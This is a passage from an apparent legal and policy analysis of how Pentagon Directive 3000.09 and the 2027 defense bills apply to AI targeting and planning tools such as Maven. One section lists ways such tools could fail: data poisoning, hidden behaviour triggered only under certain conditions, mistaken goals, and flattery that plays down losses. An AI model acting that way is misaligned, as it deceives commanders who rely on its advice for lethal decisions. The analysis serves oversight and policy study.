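Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. The law also applies to any successor directive, so Trump's rewrite would not end the notification requirement.

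Congress required notice of waivers but did not give itself a veto. It is unclear whether the law would apply if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waived the senior review under its own powers, because the statute refers to waivers "under" Directive 3000.09. Until the end of 2029, a separate law requires an annual report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 requires that report to cover legal reviews as well.

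Outsiders know little about how demanding the senior review is in practice. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

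### A chatbot that compares plans

The major's chatbot, which reads the staff's notes and writes a table, falls outside Directive 3000.09 because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." The exclusion applies even if the commander sends many ships because of the table.

The result would be the same if the model also recommended that the escorts begin by sinking a particular patrol boat. Identifying a boat for attack is very close to the directive's definition of target selection, but naming a target in text does not make software a weapon system. The directive therefore does not require the major to test the chatbot, check its figures or tell the commander that a model wrote them.

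The directive can still apply to the actions in the plan. Combatant commanders must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways that fit their design, testing, training and approval. Suppose an automatic gun system is exempt from senior review because it only defends ships, and the chatbot's version of the escort plan uses it to hunt boats across the strait. The commander would need specific approval before using it that way. A model may well lack information on the limits of the gun's approval, so someone on the staff has to look them up before recommending the plan.

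### A system that ranks targets for an officer

A harder case is software that combines radar tracks, photographs and intercepted signals, then gives an officer a ranked list of boats to attack. The officer approves or rejects each target, and a separate order goes to a ship or aircraft.

This software is arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the definition of such a system lists functions that include "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". A ranking tool does the first and something close to the second. The dictionary's broad description of a weapon system also includes related equipment. If a headquarters can't attack moving boats without the list, someone could reasonably argue that the list-making software, the radio link and the missile work as one system.

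The directive's purpose, to reduce unintended engagements, supports the same conclusion. The glossary defines these as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose the software labels a ferry as a troop carrier and the officer, with no other picture of it, approves the attack. The missile hits the vessel the officer selected, but the passengers are in the same danger as if the missile's seeker had made the mistake. A rule that requires testing the seeker but not the software misses the source of the error.

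*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the argument further and considers treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. But it concludes that this "requires updating the definition" of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which weakens the claim that the directive's current text already covers every tool in the chain.

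The usual reading excludes the ranking tool because the definition's list of functions begins with "Weapon systems that employ autonomy". The list therefore describes what a weapon system may do while remaining semi-autonomous, and performing one of those functions does not make something a weapon system. Otherwise, a spotter's camera that highlighted a tank on a screen would be a weapon system, and the exclusion for non-weapon systems would lose much of its effect.

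The dictionary's reference to self-sufficiency supports the same conclusion in most cases. A missile that can strike a boat after an officer types in the coordinates can work without the ranking software. Many of the directive's requirements would also make little sense for separate headquarters software that only produces a list. For example, Hicks required weapons to complete attacks within a set time and area and, if they cannot, to stop or ask an operator for more input, but such software does not carry out attacks.

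Senator Ruben Gallego made the same distinction in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June (Gallego 2026). He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons "or targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". A senator's letter does not settle what a department directive means, but Gallego listed recommendations separately from both kinds of weapon even though he wanted the new version to address them.

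On the text alone, the usual reading is the better one, but it has the awkward result that the directive could cover a piece of code in one setting and not in another. If engineers build the ranking software into a ship's fire-control system, which aims and launches its missiles, the software is part of a weapon system and the directive applies. The directive does not apply if the department buys the same software separately for a headquarters, even when the same officer uses the list to choose targets for the same missiles. This inconsistency is a good reason to revise the directive, as several proposals would, but it doesn't change the meaning of the text Hicks approved.

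Even if the tool's critics won this argument and the software counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, it would be exempt from the senior review. It would need realistic testing against an enemy who tries to deceive it, a legal review, a screen that trained operators can readily understand, and certification that those operators have learned the system's limits. All of these would be useful to an officer working through a list of boats. Under the usual reading, any such requirements have to come from other rules.

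### A system whose output goes straight to a munition

Suppose a contractor connects the ranking software to a missile launcher, which then fires at the boat at the top of the list. The launcher, missile and software together are a weapon system. The system is autonomous because, once somebody has switched it on, it can select a boat and attack it "without further intervention by an operator".

The contractor can't avoid the senior review by pointing out that the launcher and the software were harmless separately, because the review covers autonomous systems that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system". None of the exemptions would cover a missile that searches the strait for boats. The officials would have to approve the combination before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

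A button on the officer's screen could change how the directive classifies the weapon. If the launcher fires only after the officer approves a particular boat, the officer has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and the directive applies without the senior review. If the launcher fires after ten seconds unless the officer presses "stop", the weapon is autonomous under an operator's supervision. "Human in the loop" is a poor guide to the directive because both cases involve a person.

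An officer might also approve every boat without looking. Careless approval would not make the weapon autonomous, because the definitions depend on whether an operator selected the target and set no minimum time or standard of evidence for doing so. But if the screen gives the officer five seconds and shows only a number for each boat, its designers may have failed to allow the appropriate level of human judgment that the directive requires. The officer could also be breaching the duty to use the weapon with appropriate care.

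A headquarters could create this kind of weapon without a contractor. For example, a captain might ask a model to write the few lines of code that send the top entry on the list to the launcher. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to work outside the exempt uses without specific approval, so the commander would be in breach as soon as the link went into service. Before connecting any advisory tool to a weapon, the staff would have to determine whether the change makes the weapon autonomous and, if it does, get the senior officials' approval or a waiver.

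## Rules for AI recommendations in targeting

Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover an officer who approves boats from a separate headquarters list. Any resulting attack must still comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the joint force's targeting procedures, whether a person or a program suggested the target. Existing law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no other explicit limits on where forces may use AI in the targeting process, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, a local television station.

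### The duty to verify a target

The law of war, the treaties and customs that govern how forces fight, allows attacks only on military targets. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic duties as customary law. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, treats the protocol and customary law as the common legal standard behind American, British and NATO policies on AI.

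Directive 3000.09 places no duty of care on staff officers, but the word "plan" matters for them because an officer who puts a boat on a target list is helping to plan the attack. How far down a staff the customary duty extends is arguable, especially for a country that has not ratified the text.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Suppose the ranking software labels a ferry as a troop carrier and places it third on its list of boats in the strait. If the ferry will not be in range for two hours and a drone is nearby, sending the drone for a closer look is clearly feasible. It may not be feasible if troops are about to land from the ferry.

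If the software labels a ferry a troop carrier because of its size and speed on radar, the officer needs a different kind of evidence to verify that label, such as a photograph from that morning or a ferry timetable. The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence the staff holds "independent of the AI".

AI could also improve verification. Software that searches shipping registers, radio signals and photographs in a minute allows checks that a human team would not have had time to make. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal paper, examines how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. AI's effect on civilian safety probably depends on whether staffs use the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

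The penalties for targeting errors are uncertain, because an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, US Central Command disciplined 16 people administratively but brought no criminal charges.

### Rules of engagement and the commander

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when and against what they may use force. They are often stricter than the law. In the strait, they might allow ships to fire only at boats that are attacking or about to attack. Software that ranks boats by the damage they could do might put a moored minelayer first, even though the rules do not yet allow an attack on it. Somebody has to check the list against the current rules, which can change overnight.

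*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) lists military lawyers among the specialists needed for targeting, alongside planners, operators and intelligence personnel. It describes targeting as a command function that needs the commander's "oversight and involvement". Some targets also need attention from above the commander. A target is "sensitive" if the likely effects of striking it on civilians, property or the environment exceed a threshold set at national level, or if destroying it could do political damage.

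A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to the CNN report. Neither statement specifies how much an officer must know about a recommendation before approving it.

### Where a person must approve

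The joint targeting cycle is the sequence of tasks that leads from a commander's aims to an attack and an assessment of its results. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), a compulsory instruction issued on 8 June, divides the cycle into six phases. The table shows the ferry's progress through them, based on the instruction and general joint practice.

| Phase | What might happen to the ferry | Whose decision it needs |
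|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The commander tells the staff to protect shipping from armed boats | The commander's |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | The software nominates the ferry; analysts investigate and rank it | That of an official who may validate targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | The target engagement authority's, if a unit changes the weapon that a higher headquarters chose |
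| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | A ship or squadron receives the ferry as a target | The commander's |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Planners review the target, and a crew goes to find it | That of whoever has authority to order the attack or call it off |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts study pictures of the damage | None, unless somebody proposes another attack |

The target engagement authority is the official authorized to order an attack on a given target. Several people must approve the ferry as a target before anyone fires, but they could all be relying on the same wrong label. The commander in phase 4 may assume that the analysts in phase 2 checked the label, and the crew may assume that the commander did.

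The best chance to catch the mistake is in phase 2, which has lengthy written standards. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction on how to identify and approve targets. In the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that careless target development could, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

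The Air Force's 2026 instruction is strictest about technical work. Analysts must complete an accredited course and pass an evaluation before they estimate collateral damage. This partly makes up for the loss of President Biden's rule on AI casualty estimates, though it doesn't require anyone to test the software. Airmen who measure target coordinates need special training and certification, and they need a waiver from the Air Force's intelligence chief to use any program other than the designated one.

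No similar control applies to software that nominates or ranks targets, and the instruction never mentions AI. An airman could therefore need a certificate to measure the ferry's position to within a few metres, but not to accept a program's identification of it as a troop carrier. Unit analysts must validate location data they receive from higher headquarters, but accurate coordinates for a misidentified ferry would pass that check.

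Staffs have less time in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the normal plan. In a fictional Australian example, The Cove describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's model, and whose lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The officer invents a checking procedure on the spot, and it happens to work. An American watch officer could face the same problem.

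Army brigades and divisions use a different four-step method: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* finds that Army doctrine has not yet worked out how AI fits into this method. An Army division and an air operations centre could therefore apply different checks to machine-assisted target nominations before sending them to a joint staff.

### The 2026 revision of joint doctrine

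The department approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg described the text in June after seeing internal documents, and Amoussou (2026) summarises that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the earlier procedures, a human operator starts each action, whereas the new version envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision.

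In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human no longer always pulls the trigger. The quoted phrase does not establish this, because "actions" could mean sending a drone for another look or opening a file on a new target. Software that fired a weapon by itself would also be subject to Directive 3000.09. According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

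Even under the modest reading, a distracted officer would no longer delay the process, as happens when a person must start each step. The person would only monitor, and the process would continue unless somebody intervened. If the software is allowed to nominate targets, the ferry could move towards the commander's list because nobody objected in time.

According to Wondrasek, the revised doctrine acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but it has no ethical guidelines. The warning would help staffs more if it came with a procedure, such as a requirement to show the monitor a minimum set of facts. The unpublished text may contain such a procedure.

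Joint doctrine is authoritative, and commanders are supposed to follow it except in exceptional circumstances, but it is less clear how quickly the change will reach the people who do targeting. The Air Force instruction came out about two months after the revision, yet it cites the September 2024 joint edition. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the service updated its targeting doctrine on 1 May, adopting 50 revised joint definitions and adding requirements on reducing civilian harm. The newsletter's summary doesn't mention actions that AI initiates.

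### The Maven Smart System

The department's best-known targeting tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It now combines intelligence from many sources on a digital map, helps users find and prioritise targets, and can help assign those targets to the units that attack them.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a July study from Georgetown's CSET, traces Maven's growth. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that "did not go especially well". By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting, and a team of 20 was doing work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025.

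The comparison with 2003 covers staff numbers, not accuracy. Other technology also improved in those 19 years, so AI may not account for the whole reduction. Some of the 2,000 people were presumably copying information from one system to another, and a headquarters loses little by replacing them. But some of them may have noticed mistakes as they copied, and a team of 20 has fewer people who might recognize that a supposed troop carrier is actually a ferry.

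Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding. That status does not determine how a user must check a target.

By then US forces were using AI in the war against Iran, which had begun on 28 February. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer approving each one, since a staff can prepare many targets months in advance and several people can work at once.

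If one person spent 30 minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, the checks would take 500 hours, or about 42 twelve-hour shifts. A team of 20 could not do that in a day even if it did nothing else. At five minutes per target, seven people could finish in a day, but five minutes may not be enough to find a recent photograph. The 20-person figure comes from one corps, not Central Command, which certainly had more people.

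Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, though AI changed how that judgement worked. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, expresses more concern that judgement will become "increasingly procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Both could be right, since an officer can personally approve every target but check little more than whether the paperwork is complete. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate the results.

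### Chatbots that rank targets

In March 2026 a defence official described how the forces might add a chatbot to their targeting work. Staff could enter a list of possible targets into a generative AI system for classified networks and ask it to rank them and recommend which to strike first. People would then vet the recommendations. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) carried an extract from the account. The account describes a possible use and is not evidence that any staff had already chosen targets this way.

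A language model would add a different kind of risk from that of Maven's older image-recognition tools. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one military AI system often do not apply to another, and they discuss systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets separately. If an image program mistakes a ferry for a troop carrier, a chatbot that receives the label as text may not receive the image, and could write a persuasive paragraph on why the "troop carrier" should have priority.

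Vetting a ranking is also different from verifying a target. An officer who asks whether the third boat should be second assumes that all the boats are lawful targets. To meet the duty to verify, someone has to confirm that they are before the chatbot receives the list, and check again if circumstances change. The officer should also know which considerations the model used, because it might have ranked the boats by firepower when the commander's aim was to stop minelaying.

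In June the department was pursuing a faster tool, built on AI agents and meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds". Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about how to govern such agents. Getting options this quickly is useful against a moving target, as long as the commander can still take more time to decide.

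### The Minab school strike

During the war with Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

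Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic could not see what military users typed.

The explanations in the press are compatible with one another and with Palantir's denial. Software can process an old record as designed and still present a school as a military building. Old information can also mislead a staff that has no AI, as in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on out-of-date maps. Blaming AI for Minab would require evidence that, for example, the software hid the age of the intelligence or people skipped a check because they trusted its recommendation.

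If officials ignored warnings, a rule requiring one more human approval might not have helped, since people were already involved. A rule barring approval of a target until an analyst has answered every recorded warning would address that failure. The duty to verify arguably requires this already, because reading a warning in the file is almost always feasible.

Wondrasek notes that the new doctrine's provisions on civilian harm appeared only weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation. The timing proves little about whether the investigation prompted them, since Amoussou reports that a representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg the revision had been under way for several years.

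### Planning beyond targets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that tools like Maven could bring similar savings to other staff work. They imagine one tool that keeps Army artillery supplied with ammunition, a problem that quicker targeting makes more urgent because guns use up their shells faster. Another could shorten the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process for planning each day's flights, so that commanders could respond to events sooner.

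These are proposals rather than trials, and neither tool exists in the form they describe. They expect the tools to reduce the time and number of people needed "while maintaining quality and human judgement", but also warn of new risks.

Targeting rules would still apply to part of the air tasking cycle. If the software proposed bombing a ferry, the analysts and the target engagement authority would have the same duties as they would without it. The department does not appear to have published comparable checks for ammunition plans. A logistics officer who receives an ammunition plan from a language model can use the services' general rules on verifying output, but has no equivalent of a certified coordinate or a no-strike list.

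A mistake in such a plan can still kill people. Suppose software uses an old spreadsheet and reports that an escort ship has 40 defensive missiles, when the ship has since fired 15 and has only 25 left. The staff decides not to resupply the ship, and it runs out during an attack. Nobody has broken the law of war. Existing rules would hold the logistics officer responsible for using the wrong figure, but no special procedure would have required the officer to call the ship and check it.

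The major's comparison of the three plans has the same weakness. If the commander chooses the escort and a ship later prepares to fire on a boat, specialists will have to identify the boat, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. But the recommendation to send the ships into the strait, including the invented figure of four days for the minesweepers, could reach the commander without any of those steps.

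According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, data is the main obstacle to wider use. Units keep much of the necessary information in slides and their own spreadsheets, which the software cannot access. They first recommend making that data available. This would probably improve plans, but it would also spread old or mistaken entries faster unless each entry carried a date and the name of a person responsible for it. They also want the CDAO to pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and staffs to use the tools during real operations so that users and engineers learn from experience. An evaluation team could measure how often a tool's supply figures are wrong, preferably before a staff relies on them in a real operation.

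## Proposals to extend weapons rules to decision-support tools

An officer normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials to connect ranking software to a missile launcher, but needs no special approval to give a commander a printout of the same ranking. In 2026 several researchers and members of Congress argued that the department should narrow this difference, but disagreed about which software new rules should cover.

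### The case for regulating advice

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officials have neglected these tools because of a "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes the use of force. In their view, a tool has its main effect before anyone makes a decision, when it selects the facts and options people see. A commander reading the major's table can choose any of the three plans, but cannot weigh a warning about mines that the model left out.

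They illustrate this with a targeting cell. Analysts use a tool to produce a ranked list of possible targets from intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts. An officer picks a target and requests ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the officer requests options that use only forces already nearby. The tool returns an option that uses a weapon with a larger blast radius, with a warning about the radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. Because the tool works properly in this example, the commander and the lawyer can weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. But if the tool had undercounted the people nearby, the officer, the commander and the lawyer would all have relied on a wrong estimate, however carefully they reasoned.

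Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways such a tool could go wrong:

- Tampering. An enemy might corrupt the training data, feed the tool false sensor readings, or plant behaviour that stays hidden during tests and appears only under certain conditions.
- Mistaken goals. Developers might accidentally reward the wrong thing, so that a tool learns to prefer minor targets because they are easier to confirm.
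- Flattery. A tool might tell its users what they want to hear. If the staff's notes show that the commander favours the escort, the model might play down the likely losses.
- Escalation. Language models in simulated nuclear crises have leaned towards escalation under time pressure. A model comparing plans for the strait might likewise underrate how the hostile government would respond to an escort.

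Researchers have seen these technical failures in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that the failures could plausibly affect military tools, and they do not show how often the failures happen in a headquarters. Their evidence for overreliance is stronger because the aircraft-recognition experiments measured it in people, including cadets.

Under the proposals, the department would rewrite Directive 3000.09 to cover advisory tools and add four duties. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI suggested the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The department would keep logs and readable records of the tool's reasoning. Lawyers would review each tool as a "means or method of warfare", much as they review a new weapon.

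The duty to name an accountable person would add almost no work, but the reviews would add much more. If an officer spent five minutes on each target at each of the four phases from nomination to attack, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 28 people each working a twelve-hour shift. A large command could manage that, but it would probably lose some of the speed for which it bought the tool.

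Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the department's buying standards to favour tools whose written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the tool reached its answer. A developer can easily supply readable reasoning, but showing that it is faithful is much harder. Their proposal to require suppliers to declare any limits on faithfulness is more realistic.

They also recommend more testing before the section 1533 framework arrives, research on making tools secure, and training for commanders as well as operators. Training commanders would help the recipient of the major's brief, who may now know less about the model than the major does.

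The memo describes ranked courses of action as part of the problem, but its proposed changes to the directive mostly concern targets and engagements. The changes would add little to the comparison of three plans beyond a log and perhaps a legal review. A lawyer would also struggle to review a general-purpose chatbot as a method of warfare, because staffs also use it for routine work such as writing award citations.

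### The software that directs weapons

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS make a similar proposal out of nearly the opposite concern, that the United States is adopting autonomy too slowly. Their main example is Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drone and may need three to six people to carry out a strike with one small drone. Software called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and keeps drones out of one another's way. Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon choose targets and assign weapons by itself.

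The CSIS proposal would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Suppose the department has approved a drone as semi-autonomous because an operator picks each boat it attacks. A headquarters then installs software that sends the drone after boats nobody has picked. The present directive arguably covers that combination as a modified weapon. Under the CSIS definition, the commanding software would itself be a weapon system, so its developer could not treat it as ordinary office software.

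The proposal is less clear about tools that only give advice. Bondar and Mande also say the directive should cover "any agent operating inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, this could include the major's chatbot, since a commander might send ships into battle based on the table it produced. Their formal definition would exclude the chatbot because it cannot engage targets. The narrower reading fits their argument better, since their examples are systems that direct drones and other weapons.

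They also want the military to own the software, use it in exercises from the start, and evaluate how it fails. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write. But their definition would send more software through the directive's approval process, and they do not estimate how long that would take.

### A narrower change of definitions

Noah Tan thinks the directive needs clarification more than expansion. He would start by clarifying the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually or whether the operator's choice lapsed when the formation broke up.

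In the strait, too, an officer could order an attack on four boats leaving a harbour, and the boats could disperse among fishing vessels before the missiles reach them. A time limit on the officer's target selection, or a rule requiring a new decision if the group breaks up, would solve this problem without creating a new category of weapon.

Tan also puts more weight than CSIS on how forces choose to use a system. He describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. A definition based on what a system is "capable of" might class the Altius as autonomous, while one based on its authorised use might not. Capability is the safer test for deciding what engineers must examine, because a commander can quickly change the policy on how a system is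 used.

His second suggestion is closer to staff work. Scale AI, a technology company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans, tests and carries out a series of actions, including proposing courses of action to commanders. Tan says it is unclear how the present definitions apply to such uses. Like the major's chatbot, an agent that only proposes a plan is not a weapon system. A clarified directive would help with agents that also send a drone for another look, move a ship and pass a target to a launcher, which are much harder to classify. Tan asks the department to sort these systems into categories but does not say what a staff should do before using one that only advises.

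### Replies to the proposals

The department's standard reply is that people still make the decisions. A defence official told NOTUS that it ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This reply has some merit, because commanders relied on incomplete and slanted briefs long before chatbots, and the department doesn't test officers' judgement the way it tests weapons.

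In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute contrasts AI with conventional planning, in which many people with different expertise check one another. AI may take the same factors into account, he says, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached a decision. A flaw in a widely used model can also slant briefs in dozens of headquarters at once, whereas a colonel's bias affects only one. The official's reply therefore supports keeping the commander responsible, but it is a weak argument for leaving the tool untested.

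The objection about speed is stronger against some duties than others. Testing a planning tool before a headquarters buys it would not delay the staff who later use it. Reviewing every target at every stage would take time during the fighting, when an enemy may be moving faster. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he also warned that needless constraints could lead to missed opportunities.

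Bender also worries that officials will not loosen restrictions promptly as AI improves. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, similarly told NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within six months. For example, the models in the Army War College's experiments calculated unreliably, so a rule written at the time might have required staffs to redo every calculation by hand, which would waste hours now. A rule requiring a tool's owner to measure its error rate and report it to users would stay useful longer, because a lower rate would justify lighter checking without a change to the rule.

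Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that Congress could make any detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that it would have to review them. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that it was already written to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the coming changes because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully put into law the central role of people in deciding to use force. A principle like that is less likely to go out of date than a test procedure, but it gives staff officers much less guidance on what to do.

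### The House bill

The proposals in Congress are part of the annual defense act for fiscal 2027. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, drafted in May 2026, would give the Secretary one year to update the department's policies on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and on AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The listed examples include operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering", the choice of a weapon for a target.

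Clark called this a "big change". It would be the first of these rules to treat machine-written plans as part of the use of force. However, under the text, the Secretary must revise Directive 3000.09 but may also create or revise other policies, so the new rules for advisory tools could end up in a separate document with less strict terms.

The updated policies would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use. For each category, the department would set rules on approval, oversight and authorised use. Testing and training would have to match the risk. The policies would also cover audit records, operators' ability to intervene, and the return to service of systems whose software, model or data has changed. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House text came to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible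 for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

These requirements are vague. Rules on approval must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and rules on intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". The department could satisfy both with a short checklist. Congress would have some way to notice if it did, because the Secretary would have to report twice a year through 2032 on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

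Another part of the bill, section 1512, would speed up adoption by setting an objective of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. If both sections became law, officials would have to retest planning tools quickly enough to keep up with frequent model changes, or decide that many changes were too small to require retesting. Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents, which could show whether officials' decisions about retesting were sound.

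The House Armed Services Committee also asked for a report by 1 March 2027 on Project Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that uses AI agents for military planning and simulation. The report must cover how the project affects the quality and speed of joint planning, and whether it finds non-obvious strategies. The committee did not ask how often the agents invent or omit facts, though an honest account of quality would include both.

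### The Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

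The Senate committee would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, along with the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The department's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The office may struggle to do so because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funds by two-thirds.

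The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the process as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which seems broad enough to include some advisory tools. According to NOTUS, the text also forbids using AI to plan military attacks without appropriate human judgement. That limit would depend on how a person uses a model, regardless of its intended purpose. But the text does not specify what the judgement must involve, so reading a model's plan and agreeing with it might be enough.

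A central repository would hold data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered planning tools, it could be the most valuable item in either bill for staff advice. Suppose the major catches the false figure for the minesweepers and reports it. From forty similar reports by other headquarters, planners would learn that the model often invents sailing times, which no single staff could establish from one bad table. People would need to feel safe reporting mistakes they had nearly passed on, because a staff officer who expects blame will probably just correct the figure without reporting it.

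The committee would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is firmer than the 2025 statement of policy, but neither covers advice that informs the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include it.

Another section would require a study of how AI affects the skills that military personnel need to keep, which might begin to answer Captain Lugo's question about who will be able to check the models in the future.

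### What the bills would do for the crisis brief

The House text covers more kinds of planning, while the Senate text is more specific about what a covered system must do. The table shows how each text applies to the major's comparison of the escort, the carrier group and the route around the strait.

| Question | House committee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Would it cover software built to compare plans? | Yes, if the plans involve the use of force | Probably, if a plan includes an attack |
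| Would it cover a general-purpose chatbot used for the same job? | Arguable | Probably, if the major uses it to plan an attack |
| Would somebody have to test the tool? | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, if it counts as a covered AI capability |
| Could the false minesweeper figure leave a record? | Yes, through audit rules or incident reports | Yes, through the incident repository |
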